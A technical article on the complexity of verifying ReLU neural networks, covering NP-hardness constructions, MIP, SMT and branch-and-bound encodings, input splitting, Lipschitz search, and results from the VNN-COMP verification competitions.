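The input 59/128 lies just above the code point 29/64 and gets a penalty of 1/2. The inputs 3/8 and 5/8 contain the digit 2 and get the full penalty of 1. After v applications, F is zero at exactly 2^v points. Each further application replaces each point with two new points nearby, as in the construction of a fractal. The network stays small because copies of one small block can single out exponentially many points.

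F jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/4 and at 3/4, so a ReLU network cannot compute it. Bournez and colleagues replace each jump with a steep ramp of width ε. Two neurons per layer can compute the resulting function, which is still zero at every code point, but the ramps create additional zeros. For example, the ramp sends the input 1/4 − 3ε/4 to 3/4, and the next application sends 3/4 to 0. This input therefore gets no penalty after two applications, although it is not a two-digit code point.

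Every such false zero lies within ε of a shorter code, in this case 1/4, or 0.1 in base 4. Another part of the network builds a new code from the digits of x and writes 1 for each missing digit, so 1/4 becomes 0.11 in base 4, or 5/16, which represents (true, true). Inputs near 1/4 end up near 5/16, and the clause checks work almost as they do for a genuine assignment.

The remaining difference is tiny at first, but the clause checks can magnify it by a factor exponential in the number of variables times the number of clauses, so the proof makes ε small enough to compensate. The denominator of ε is a power of 4 whose exponent grows quadratically, so ε takes only polynomially many bits.

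The final output is the number of false clauses plus the penalty. If the formula is satisfiable, the output is 0 at some x. If not, the output is at least 1/2 for every x between 0 and 1, so even a rough estimate of its minimum would decide 3-SAT. Bournez and colleagues use a known result about approximating 3-SAT to widen this gap. They show that, for formulas with c clauses, it is NP-hard to distinguish a minimum of 0 from one of almost c/8.

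The penalty needs its own neuron throughout the clause checks, which raises the width from 3 to 4. Starting p at the value of the penalty would save this neuron, but the clause checks would then fail for some inputs on the ramps.

The lower bound is weaker for narrow networks than for wide ones. In the hard 3-SAT instances, the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables v, so the narrow network has on the order of v² neurons. The ETH then rules out a running time of 2^o(√m), compared with 2^o(m) for networks with one wide hidden layer. A narrow network may therefore be considerably easier to verify than a wide one with the same number of neurons, even though both problems are NP-complete.

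### Running a narrow network in a loop

*Iterated Narrow Networks*, another preprint by three of the four authors, studies networks of width 4 that repeatedly receive their own output as input. These networks have four inputs rather than one, each between 0 and 1, and the starting points fill a four-dimensional box. The question is whether some starting point reaches a given target region.

The complexity depends on the limit on the number of repetitions:

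- the problem is NP-complete if the instance writes the limit in unary, as a string of that many marks;
- it is NEXPTIME-complete if the instance writes the limit in binary, which is exponentially shorter;
- it is undecidable if there is no limit.

The proof builds a network that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. One number stores the tape to the left of the machine's current position, a second stores the tape to the right together with the machine's internal state, and a third serves as working space. The tape symbols are again the base-4 digits 1 and 3.

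The fourth number is a penalty for invalid digits. In each repetition, the network checks only the digits it is about to use, computes an error that is zero if they are valid and positive otherwise, and replaces the penalty with the larger of its old value and this error. Once the penalty is positive, it can therefore never return to zero. The target region includes only points with zero penalty, which excludes every starting point that leads the machine to read an invalid digit. The fractal gadget instead checks a fixed number of digits before the clause checks begin, which would not be enough here because a Turing machine may use more and more of its tape.

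An earlier proof established undecidability for ReLU networks in a loop, with three inputs and six hidden layers. The new construction limits width instead of depth, and its depth grows with the size of the machine. If the machine is universal, meaning that it can run any program written on its tape, the construction gives a single fixed network for which no algorithm can decide, for every starting point, whether the network ever reaches the target.

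*Iterated Narrow Networks* also proves NP-completeness for a single pass through a network of width 4, but with four inputs, so the result with one input is stronger in this respect.

### Hardness and network size

*Iterated Narrow Networks* concludes that the computation needed for verification grows with depth, or with the number of repetitions, rather than with width. This is a fair description of networks with few inputs. A network of width 4 always counts as one, because its output can depend on at most four weighted sums of the inputs. Width also matters when the number of inputs can grow. The 3-SAT network, for example, is hard to verify even though it always has a single hidden layer.

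Ferlez and Shoukry's claim that verification is not inherently hard as a function of network size therefore holds only for some ways of growing a network. If the numbers of inputs and hidden layers are fixed, adding neurons increases the running time only polynomially. If the number of layers can grow, verification is NP-hard even with one input and, according to the October preprint, even with four neurons per layer.

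This is consistent with their theorems, which cover networks with one hidden layer and networks in lattice form, but it limits how far the lattice result extends. Verifying a lattice network with one input takes polynomial time in the size of its lattice form, so an algorithm that converted every deep network with one input to lattice form in polynomial time would imply P = NP. No such algorithm exists, even if P = NP, because the lattice form of h copies of the tent map is exponentially larger than the network itself.

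## What each encoding splits into cases: neurons, regions or boxes of inputs

A verifier that always reaches a definite answer must split a hard question into easier cases. The encoding determines whether those cases are states of neurons, linear regions or boxes of inputs. The exponent of the worst-case running time depends on a different quantity for each choice.

Most of these verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier computes an upper bound on the output over all inputs in the current case. If the bound is low enough to prove the property for those inputs, it closes the case. If it finds an input that violates the property, the search ends. Otherwise it splits the case in two and repeats on each part. The cases form a tree, and tighter bounds close branches earlier, which keeps the tree small.

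### Neurons as binary variables

The NP membership proof replaced each ReLU with one of two sets of linear constraints. A mixed-integer program combines both sets and lets a binary variable choose between them. Suppose a neuron receives the sum z and outputs y = ReLU(z), and z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write the neuron as

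y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

Each value of a gives one of the two states:

- If a = 1, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z this gives y = z, and y ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0, so the neuron is active. The third inequality becomes y ≤ u, which holds anyway.
- If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. The fourth inequality becomes y ≤ z − l, which holds anyway because z is at least l.

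A neuron with sum z and output y needs only the equation y = z if z is never negative, and only y = 0 if z is never positive. As *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes, the number of free binary variables therefore equals the number of unstable neurons, those whose sum can be either positive or negative. With k unstable neurons, verification requires solving about 2^k LPs in the worst case.

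In the example network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), all three neurons are unstable on the unit square. If x₁ is between 3/4 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 1/4, the first neuron is always active and the second is always inactive, so only the third needs a binary variable.

A network can have far fewer unstable neurons than neurons in total. Tjeng and colleagues counted the unstable neurons in handwritten-digit classifiers when each input pixel could change by up to 0.1. A network with 48,064 ReLU neurons had 312 unstable ones on average. Two smaller networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLU neurons each, but different training, averaged 121 and 546.

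These counts depend on how the verifier computes its bounds. Interval arithmetic passes lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer. This is fast, but it ignores how the neurons' outputs depend on each other. In the example network, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives f an upper bound of 2, which would require the first two neurons to both output 1. But they are never both active. If a second hidden layer computes ReLU(f − 5/4), interval arithmetic classifies this neuron as unstable, although it is always inactive. A tighter bound from an LP would remove its binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues therefore try interval arithmetic first and solve LPs only for the neurons it leaves unstable.

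### Bounds from relaxed binary variables

Solvers rarely try all 2^k combinations. They first relax the problem by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the whole program into a single LP. Eliminating a then leaves the upper limit

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

which is the straight line between the neuron's outputs at z = l and z = u. For the example network on the unit square, l = −1 and u = 1 for every neuron. The first two outputs are then at most (1 + x₁ − x₂)/2 and (1 + x₂ − x₁)/2, which add up to 1. The third output is never negative, so f is at most 1. This one LP proves that f stays below 5/4, which took eight LPs with activation patterns and four with linear regions.

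A relaxed LP can also have solutions that the network cannot produce. At (1/2, 1/2), the relaxed output can be 1, but the network outputs 0. If a solver gets this point when checking whether f can reach 3/4, it has neither found a violation nor proved that none exists, so it must split. If it makes the first neuron active, then y₁ = x₁ − x₂, and the relaxed output is at most (1 + x₁ − x₂)/2, which equals 1 only at (1, 0). The network also outputs 1 there, so one split is enough to find a violation.

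Better relaxations need fewer splits but more inequalities. The third neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), outputs 0 at (1, 0), but its relaxation allows any value up to 1/2. Adding y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ x₂ removes this error. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) derives a formulation for single neurons that is "ideal", meaning that the binary variable is 0 or 1 at every corner of the relaxed set. The number of inequalities it requires grows exponentially with the number of inputs to the neuron. Even this formulation does not make the relaxation of a whole network exact, because it treats each neuron separately.

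### Solvers that postpone the split

Reluplex is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which combines a search over logical cases with a solver for a particular kind of arithmetic, in this case linear arithmetic. To avoid splitting on every ReLU, Katz and colleagues let the solver temporarily violate the ReLU equations and fix the violations as it goes.

The example network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero. The solver raises the network's output to 0.5 and balances this by setting the first neuron's output to 0.5. That neuron's sum is still 0, which violates its ReLU equation, so the solver raises the sum to 0.5 and then sets the input to 0.5 to match. The second neuron's sum becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0. Every equation now holds, so the solver has found an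 answer without splitting on either neuron.

In experiments, Reluplex split a neuron only after five attempts to repair it. Each split gives new bounds that can fix the state of other neurons. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. When a case turns out to be impossible, the solver identifies which split caused the contradiction and can undo several splits at once.

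Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also splits on neurons but searches for solutions within each case differently. It adds up the violations of the ReLU equations and looks for a point where the total is zero (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). It also recomputes bounds for the whole network after each split. An optional mode passes the problem to a commercial mixed-integer solver instead.

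If Marabou finds that no violation exists, it can produce a proof that a separate program can check. The proof is a tree with a short linear-arithmetic argument at each leaf, so its length grows with the number of cases and can be exponential. This fits the expectation that safe networks have no short certificates in general.

The order of the splits also affects the size of the tree. BaBSR estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bounds. FSB uses these estimates to choose a few candidate neurons, then tries splitting each one before deciding. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes FSB as a special case of looking ahead in the tree. Such methods can shorten the search considerably, but none is known to avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

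Neuron splitting is exact for ReLU networks if the solver uses exact arithmetic. Reluplex rounds numbers for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on the rounding error do not guarantee a correct answer. For smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, splitting neurons can improve the bounds but cannot give a complete verifier, as *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) points out.

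### Boxes of inputs

Listing the regions is also exact, and in the worst case there are about w^(hd) of them. Cutting the input space into boxes, without regard to where the neurons switch, is a simpler way to divide it.

For example, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 for f on the unit square, which is too high to prove that f stays below 5/4. Cutting the square in half at x₁ = 1/2 lowers the bound to 3/2 on each half. Cutting each half at x₂ = 1/2 gives four smaller squares, each with a bound of 1. Bounding seven boxes therefore proves the property without any LPs.

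Splitting inputs has some advantages over splitting neurons. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) emphasises that every case remains a box, described by a lower and an upper limit on each input. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) adds that smaller boxes make it easy to tighten the bounds in every layer. Splitting a neuron may not improve the bounds in earlier layers.

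The disadvantage of splitting inputs is that halving each one doubles the number of boxes. Five inputs give 32 boxes, but 784 inputs give 2^784. Halving only a few of the 784 achieves little. If all 784 pixels contribute equally to the uncertainty in a sum, halving the range of one pixel shrinks the interval for that sum by less than 0.07%. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) therefore considers only neuron splits. When there are few inputs, it helps to choose well which one to split. According to *When to Trust AI* (2023), the verifier ReluVal uses the network's gradients to make this choice, and BaBSB estimates how much each possible split would improve the bounds.

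Splitting boxes does not always lead to an exact answer. Consider a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with two identical neurons, for x between 0 and 1. Its output is always 0, but on an interval of length s, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of s because it treats the two neurons as independent. Splitting the range into a thousand equal intervals therefore proves only that the output is at most 0.001, and no finite number of splits can prove that it is at most 0.

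An LP would settle this example immediately, since both neurons are always active. But LPs do not solve the problem in general, because the edges of the boxes may never line up with the places where neurons switch. In the example network, the first two neurons switch along the diagonal of the square. However small the boxes are, some contain part of the diagonal, and both neurons are unstable in those boxes.

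Input splitting is therefore usually only δ-complete, meaning that it either proves the property or finds an input within δ of violating it. This guarantee holds for any common activation function, including the sigmoid. For a ReLU network, a verifier can get an exact answer by starting with boxes and switching to neuron splitting in those that remain undecided.

### Bounds from the steepest slope

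DeepGO, a tool by Ruan and colleagues, evaluates the network only at chosen points. It bounds the output everywhere else with a Lipschitz constant K, an upper limit on the slope.

The tent map T(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 1/2) shows how this works for one input between 0 and 1. Its steepest slope is 2, so K = 3 is a valid limit. T is 0 at both ends of the interval. Lines that rise from the two ends with slope 3 meet at x = 1/2 at a height of 3/2, and T cannot exceed these lines. The search therefore evaluates T at 1/2 and gets 1. Lines from the three known points now meet at 5/12 and 7/12, at a height of 5/4. T equals 5/6 at both points, and after these evaluations the lines meet no higher than 25/24, so T cannot exceed 25/24.

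Five evaluations therefore show that the maximum lies between 1 and about 1.042. The search stops when the gap between these limits is at most a chosen tolerance ε. With ε = 0.05, it stops here and proves that T is at most 1.05. The search would never prove that T is at most 1, although this is true, because the upper limit approaches 1 without reaching it.

With several inputs, the errors of DeepGO's nested searches add up, so d searches with tolerance ε can have a total error of d · ε. To keep the total at ε, each search needs a tolerance of ε/d. In the worst case, this multiplies the number of evaluations by d^d, which is about 17 million for eight inputs.

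Leaving this factor aside, we can estimate how many evaluations the search needs in the worst case. Evaluating the network at one point limits the output to within ε only at points less than ε/K away. If each of the d inputs has a range of length r, the search needs roughly K · r/ε points per input, or (K · r/ε)^d in total. With K = 10, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 points for two inputs and 10 billion for five.

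No method that relies only on evaluations and a known Lipschitz constant K can avoid this growth in the worst case. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) point out in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* that even a constant function takes many evaluations to certify. A single evaluation finds its maximum, but proving that there is no narrow peak between the evaluated points takes about (K/ε)^d evaluations on a domain of fixed size. A method that uses the network's weights may prove the same fact by solving one LP.

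Verification needs a small tolerance only where the output comes close to its limit. If the output is 0.5 below the limit everywhere and K = 10, about 20 points per input are enough. If it is only 0.1 below the limit, about 100 points are needed.

Ruan and colleagues write that the performance of their method does not depend on the size of the network. However, larger networks take longer to evaluate, and the number of evaluations is independent of size only if K stays the same. Deep networks can be hard for the method even with one input, because K can grow with depth. For example, twenty copies of the tent map in a row have 40 neurons and a slope of 2^20, so the search may need on the order of a million points.

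Computing the smallest valid K is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, by an earlier result. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a valid K quickly, but it can be much too large. For ten copies of the tent map composed in sequence, the true slope is 1,024 and the product of the norms is 102,400,000.

DeepGO avoids this by estimating K as the steepest slope between neighbouring points evaluated so far, multiplied by a factor above 1. This estimate can be too low, which makes the bounds invalid. Suppose a network outputs 0 for all inputs between 0 and 10, except for a narrow peak of height 1 at x = 3. A search that evaluates 0, 5 and 10 gets 0 each time, so it estimates a slope of 0 and returns 0 as the maximum.

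Ruan and colleagues argue that the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant as the number of evaluations grows. Their argument requires evaluations throughout the interval, but a low estimate can end the search before then. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same kind of estimate. The guarantee avoids this problem only if K comes from a proven bound.

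### Asking a question with fewer inputs

Because the number of input dimensions matters so much for these methods, changing the question so that fewer dimensions vary makes it easier for some encodings, but the answer then usually covers fewer input points.

The simplest change is to hold most inputs fixed. Ruan and colleagues let only eight of 196 pixels vary. For one image, their tool DeepGO computed that the network's confidence in the correct digit never fell below 74.36%, so no change to these eight pixels could alter the label. The result does not cover changes to the other 188 pixels. There are about 4.7 · 10^13 ways to choose eight pixels, and even a separate proof for each choice would not cover changes to nine pixels at once.

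Another option is to move all inputs together along a line. Starting from an image p, let the allowed images be p + t · v, where v is a fixed direction and t is a number. If every entry of v is 1, for instance, t makes the whole image brighter or darker. The first hidden layer then receives

W₁(p + t · v) + b₁ = (W₁v) · t + (W₁p + b₁),

so the result is a network with the single input t and the same hidden neurons as before. With one hidden layer of m neurons, it has at most m + 1 linear pieces.

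A proof that covers only a line of inputs can make an unsafe network look safe. On the diagonal x₁ = x₂ = t of the unit square, the example network computes −ReLU(2t − 1), which is never positive, but at the corner (1, 0) its output is 1.

Several numbers can describe a richer set of changes. Tjeng and colleagues mention applying a convolution to the original image, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. For a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, the nine weights can serve as the inputs, whatever the size of the image. A proof then covers every blur or other filter with weights in the allowed range, but not independent noise in single pixels. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, describes a competition benchmark that similarly turns bias fields (smooth changes in brightness across an image) into an ordinary verification problem with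 separate limits on each input.

These examples work because each pixel is an affine function of the new inputs. Under rotation, a pixel's value does not change linearly with the angle, so covering a range of angles requires either an approximation with guaranteed error bounds or a larger set that contains all the rotated images.

An image generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called latent variables, into an image. Feeding its output into a classifier gives a combined network whose inputs are the latent variables. If both are ReLU networks, the combined network can be verified exactly. But the proof covers only images that the generator produces from the allowed latent values. Those images may not include real photographs, and some may be unrealistic.

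The generator also adds neurons and layers. Suppose a classifier with 784 inputs has one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and a generator with ten latent variables has two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The classifier alone has at most 2^50, or about 10^15, activation patterns. The bound on the number of linear regions in the combined network is about 5 · 10^36. Adding the generator therefore makes the worst-case bound much larger, even though it reduces the number of inputs from 784 to ten.

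Replacing the inputs with the sums that a narrow first hidden layer receives, as described earlier, preserves the original property. All the other changes above replace it with a weaker one, which should be stated along with the result.

### Comparing the worst cases

The table compares three networks. The last column assumes that the Lipschitz search needs 100 points per input, that is, K · r/ε = 100.

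| Network | Activation patterns | Bound on linear regions | Points in a Lipschitz search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, one layer of 1,000 neurons | 2^1000, about 10^301 | 500,501 | 10^4 |
| 784 inputs, one layer of 50 neurons | 2^50, about 10^15 | 2^50, about 10^15 | 10^1568 |
| 5 inputs, six layers of 50 neurons | 2^300, about 10^90 | 50^30, about 10^51 | 10^10 |

For the first network, dividing the input space is clearly better in the worst case. For the second, splitting by region is no better than splitting by activation pattern, and searching over inputs is infeasible.

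The third network has the same dimensions as the collision-avoidance networks. Its bound of 50^30 comes from the rough formula w^(hd), but even the sharper bound given earlier, about 2 · 10^38, is too many regions to list. The Lipschitz search has the smallest number in this row, but its answer is approximate, and K may be large for a network with six hidden layers.

These numbers are all upper bounds and do not predict running times. Katz and colleagues checked one property on 42 collision-avoidance networks and needed 23,940 splits, an average of 570 per network. Checking another property on a single network of the same size took 548,496 splits, almost a thousand times that average but still far below 2^300.

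A smaller upper bound on the number of cases does not guarantee a faster search either. To prove a property, region listing has to visit every region that contains allowed inputs, whereas neuron splitting can sometimes prove it with one relaxed LP. The number of unstable neurons is also more informative than the total number of neurons. If a layer-by-layer listing skips neurons whose state is already known, a layer with kᵢ unstable neurons divides each existing region into at most r(kᵢ, d) pieces, where r is the bound for one hidden layer given earlier. With five inputs and ten unstable neurons in each of six layers, this gives at most 638^6, or about 7 · 10^16, regions. There are 2^60, or about 10^18, patterns, so the advantage of regions shrinks from a factor of about 10^52 to about 17.

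### How to choose an encoding

The choice of encoding depends mainly on how many unstable neurons, varying inputs and hidden layers there are. The thresholds below are rules of thumb.

1. Remove inputs that the constraints hold fixed and count the rest. If the first hidden layer has fewer neurons than this, count its neurons instead.
2. Compute bounds for every neuron over the allowed inputs, starting with interval arithmetic and using LPs where it leaves a neuron unstable. If the bounds on the output already prove the property, no splitting is necessary.
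3. Count the unstable neurons. With up to about 20, split on neurons or use a mixed-integer program, however many inputs there are. Even the worst case is then about a million LPs.
4. If there are more unstable neurons but only a few inputs and one or two hidden layers, calculate the bound on the number of regions from the unstable neurons in each layer. List the regions if this number is manageable.
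5. If there are few inputs but many layers, split the inputs into boxes, and split on neurons in the boxes that remain undecided. When Marabou divides a problem among several processors, it splits inputs by default only if there are at most ten. A Lipschitz search is an alternative if an approximate answer is enough and a proven K is available.
6. If there are many inputs and many unstable neurons, split on neurons with the tightest affordable bounds and set a time limit. If the search does not finish, consider a smaller set of allowed inputs or a question with fewer inputs.

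Because the worst-case numbers predict so little, a second solver is worth trying when the first one stalls. Wu and colleagues added the mixed-integer mode to Marabou because that mode and Marabou's own search can succeed on different problems. König found that leading verifiers complement each other and that none is consistently the best.

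## How the encodings perform on real verification problems

Worst-case bounds favour splitting inputs when a network has few inputs and splitting neurons when it has many inputs. Early practice was consistent with this. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* introduced a rule for choosing which neuron to split because earlier methods often failed on convolutional networks with many inputs.

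The broadest comparisons now come from an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which runs verifiers on the same problems and on rented computers of equal cost. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe an edition with eight teams and 25 benchmarks, which are sets of related problems. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned ten points for correctly proving a property or finding a violation, and lost 150 for an incorrect answer.

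### Splitting inputs and splitting neurons

The competition compares whole tools, which differ in how they compute bounds as well as in what they split. Some of the simpler entries allow a rough comparison of splitting choices, but a controlled experiment would run one verifier twice and change only what it splits.

Agate splits only inputs and bounds each resulting box with interval arithmetic. SuperSimple does not split. It searches for a violation by repeatedly moving an input in the direction that brings the output closer to violating the property, then tries once to prove the property with linear bound propagation. This method bounds each neuron by linear functions instead of two numbers, so it keeps some of the dependencies between neurons that interval arithmetic ignores. Bright combines linear bounds with branch and bound and can fix the states of neurons. PyRAT can split inputs on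 small problems and splits neurons on larger ReLU networks.

The table shows how many properties each tool proved. The α,β-CROWN column gives the competition winner's result for comparison.

| Benchmark | d | m | Time limit | α,β-CROWN | Agate | SuperSimple | Bright | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice | 2 | varies | about 600 s | 20 | 6 | 0 | 19 | 20 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 116 s | 139 | 85 | 54 | 133 | 139 |
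| safeNLP | 30 | 128 | 20 s | 418 | 162 | 161 | 278 | 387 |
| SAT ReLU | 2–100 | up to 700 | about 100 s | 50 | 1 | 31 | 50 | 39 |
| CORA | 784 or 3,072 | 1,750 | about 30 s | 25 | 0 | 21 | 23 | 24 |

With two or five inputs, Agate proved more properties than SuperSimple, although its bounds are cruder. With 30 inputs the two were practically level. On the image classifiers in the last row, Agate proved nothing, while SuperSimple proved 21 properties without splitting. This is what one would expect if halving every input multiplies the number of boxes by 2^d. The comparison is only suggestive, because Agate was an early version of a new tool. (A bug also invalidated the violations it reported, but this does not affect the number of proofs.)

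The SAT ReLU benchmark uses the construction from the NP-hardness proof to encode 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks with one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons. Four tools, including Bright and α,β-CROWN, solved all 100. Networks from a hardness proof are therefore not necessarily hard to verify at this size, just as formulas with 100 variables are usually easy for a modern SAT solver. The benchmark exposed weaknesses in other tools, including SuperSimple, which gave 14 incorrect or unsupported answers.

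### Few inputs do not guarantee an easy problem

In 2017, Katz and colleagues verified ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Their solver took between seconds and days per property and did not finish some properties. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems, each within two minutes. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on the first 45 problems. Its developers recommend input splitting for problems of this size, which matches the recommendation based on the worst-case bounds.

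Another tool, nnenum, also proved all 139 safe properties. It pushes a set of inputs through the network layer by layer, trying coarser approximations before its most exact mode. In that mode it splits the set wherever a neuron switches, which amounts to listing the linear regions that contain allowed inputs. The worst-case bound for these networks is about 2 · 10^38 regions, yet nnenum took between 1 and 78 seconds on the same 45 problems. PyRAT was usually faster, but it ran on a graphics processor, while nnenum ran on ordinary processors.

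On the lattice networks, nnenum proved 3 of the 20 safe properties and NNV, which also uses exact set propagation, proved 8, although these networks have only two inputs and should suit region listing even better. Size is a likely reason, since the largest network has 67 million parameters and every region requires calculations with the network's weight matrices. The polynomial bound for region listing includes these calculations in poly(N), where they are easy to overlook. Four general-purpose verifiers solved all 32 lattice problems, which come from the experiments that Ferlez and colleagues used to demonstrate their specialised tool.

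Small networks can be difficult too. One control benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, has six inputs and a network with 275 parameters. The task is to verify stability, meaning that a controlled drone returns to its target state. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 safe properties, but no other tool proved any within the limit of about half a minute. PyRAT did find eight violations, so it could at least process the problems.

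At the other extreme, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 150,528 inputs and 138 million parameters. Some properties let a single pixel vary, and others let all of them vary. The number of inputs and the number of neurons are therefore poor predictors of difficulty across very different networks and properties.

### Bounds, unstable neurons and training

SuperSimple's results also indicate how often splitting is necessary. Across the main track, it found 1,007 violations to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but it proved only 544 properties to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. A simple search is often enough to find a violation, but most of the proofs in the competition required something stronger than one set of bounds.

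The share of proofs that need splitting is probably lower outside the competition. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that simple bounds could already verify, and SuperSimple proved none of the remaining ones. On 150 malware classification problems, it proved 120 properties, one fewer than the winner. Violations can also be hard to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of the deliberately hidden violations in SoundnessBench, and SuperSimple found none.

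The best evidence that unstable neurons cause difficulty comes from a program called ReluSplitter. It rewrites a network so that the function stays the same but some stable neurons become unstable. For example, suppose a neuron receives a sum z between 1 and 3. It is always active and outputs z. One can replace it with two neurons, because

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

Both new neurons are unstable, so a solver may now have to split, even though the network computes the same function as before. If the solver relaxes the two neurons separately, the right-hand side at z = 2 can take any value between 1.5 and 2.5 instead of exactly 2.

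The 2026 competition included 120 ReluSplitter problems, some on original networks and others on rewritten networks, which had three times the time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them, each proving 96 properties. PyRAT proved 70, Bright 58 and SuperSimple 28. Ladner and colleagues do not separate the results for original and rewritten networks, so these totals do not measure how much harder the rewriting made each problem. But the rewriting leaves the inputs, the property and the function unchanged, so any added difficulty must come from how the network represents the function.

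Training affects the bounds and the number of unstable neurons, as the counts by Tjeng and colleagues showed for two networks with the same architecture. A new benchmark in the 2026 competition provides larger-scale evidence. Its developer trained six image classifiers with a method that favours networks whose interval bounds already prove the correct label, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows the percentage of images on which the verifier ran out of time.

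| Images and largest pixel change | Standard width | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

The CIFAR-10 networks had fewer timeouts at 8/255 than at 2/255, even though, for a fixed network, allowing larger changes can never reduce the number of unstable neurons. This is probably because each network was trained for its own range of changes, and training for the larger range had a stronger effect on the bounds. It also reduced accuracy on unmodified images from about 84% to about 57%. Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255, so the effect of the number of neurons depends on how the network was trained.

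### No single encoding is always best

König tested eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images per classifier. In the main analysis, each pixel could change by up to 0.012. The following results are for ReLU networks without pooling layers.

| Images and verifiers | Problems | Solved by at least one | Solved by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, five CPU verifiers | 2,500 | 1,913 | 42 |
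| MNIST digits, three GPU verifiers | 2,500 | 2,308 | 948 |
| CIFAR-10, five CPU verifiers | 2,500 | 972 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, three GPU verifiers | 2,500 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

König reports that nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems in the 2022 competition that the other could not. This is better evidence that the verifiers complement each other than a large difference between the last two columns, which one excellent verifier and one very poor one would also produce.

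For CIFAR-10, 2,262 of the 2,364 problems that the GPU verifiers solved in his table had violations, so only 102 were proofs. When verifiers disagreed, he counted the property as safe, because some verifiers do not return a violating input to check. Some zeros elsewhere in the table cannot be literal counts. In one category with a single verifier, "at least one" is 556 and "all" is 0, though the two should be equal.

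In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN came close to dominating, solving at least as many problems as any other tool on 22 of the 24 main benchmarks. This is consistent with König's results, because he tested older versions with default settings, while competition teams can adapt their tools to the benchmarks. α,β-CROWN also contains several encodings. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, adds further inequalities to tighten the bounds, and uses mixed-integer programs for smaller networks. Vibecheck, which finished second, combines bound propagation, set propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound.

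A tool can score well without proving its answers. SobolBox, which only samples and optimises over inputs, got full marks on the lattice benchmark because all its answers were correct, but its developer acknowledges that its "safe" answers are not proofs. On another benchmark, which has 50 problems, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 violations, so at least one problem counted as both safe and unsafe. The rules permit this when a reported violation misses the output constraints by at most 0.0001, a gap that rounding could explain.

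### How many regions ordinary networks have

Networks that reach the worst-case number of regions need carefully chosen weights. Twenty copies of the tent map, for instance, have 1,048,576 linear pieces. Halving the output weights of every copy changes the tent map into

ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0. The next copy receives only numbers between 0 and 1/2, where it passes its input on unchanged. The whole network now has two pieces, however many copies it contains.

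In 2019, Hanin and Rolnick proved that in networks with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the total number of neurons, m, even when the network is deep. With d inputs, the average number of activation patterns is at most about m^d, up to a factor that depends on how the weights are chosen. This exponent does not depend on depth, unlike the exponent in the worst-case bound of about w^(hd) for h layers of width w. On average, six random layers of 50 neurons therefore behave more like one layer of 300. They also counted patterns during training and found no exponential growth.

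These results help explain why region listing can succeed on networks such as ACAS Xu. They also make it promising for questions with one or two inputs, such as changing the brightness of an image. Changing the brightness moves the image along a line in input space, and a verifier may need to check only thousands of pieces along that line in a network with thousands of neurons. But an average over random weights does not bound the number of regions in a particular trained network.

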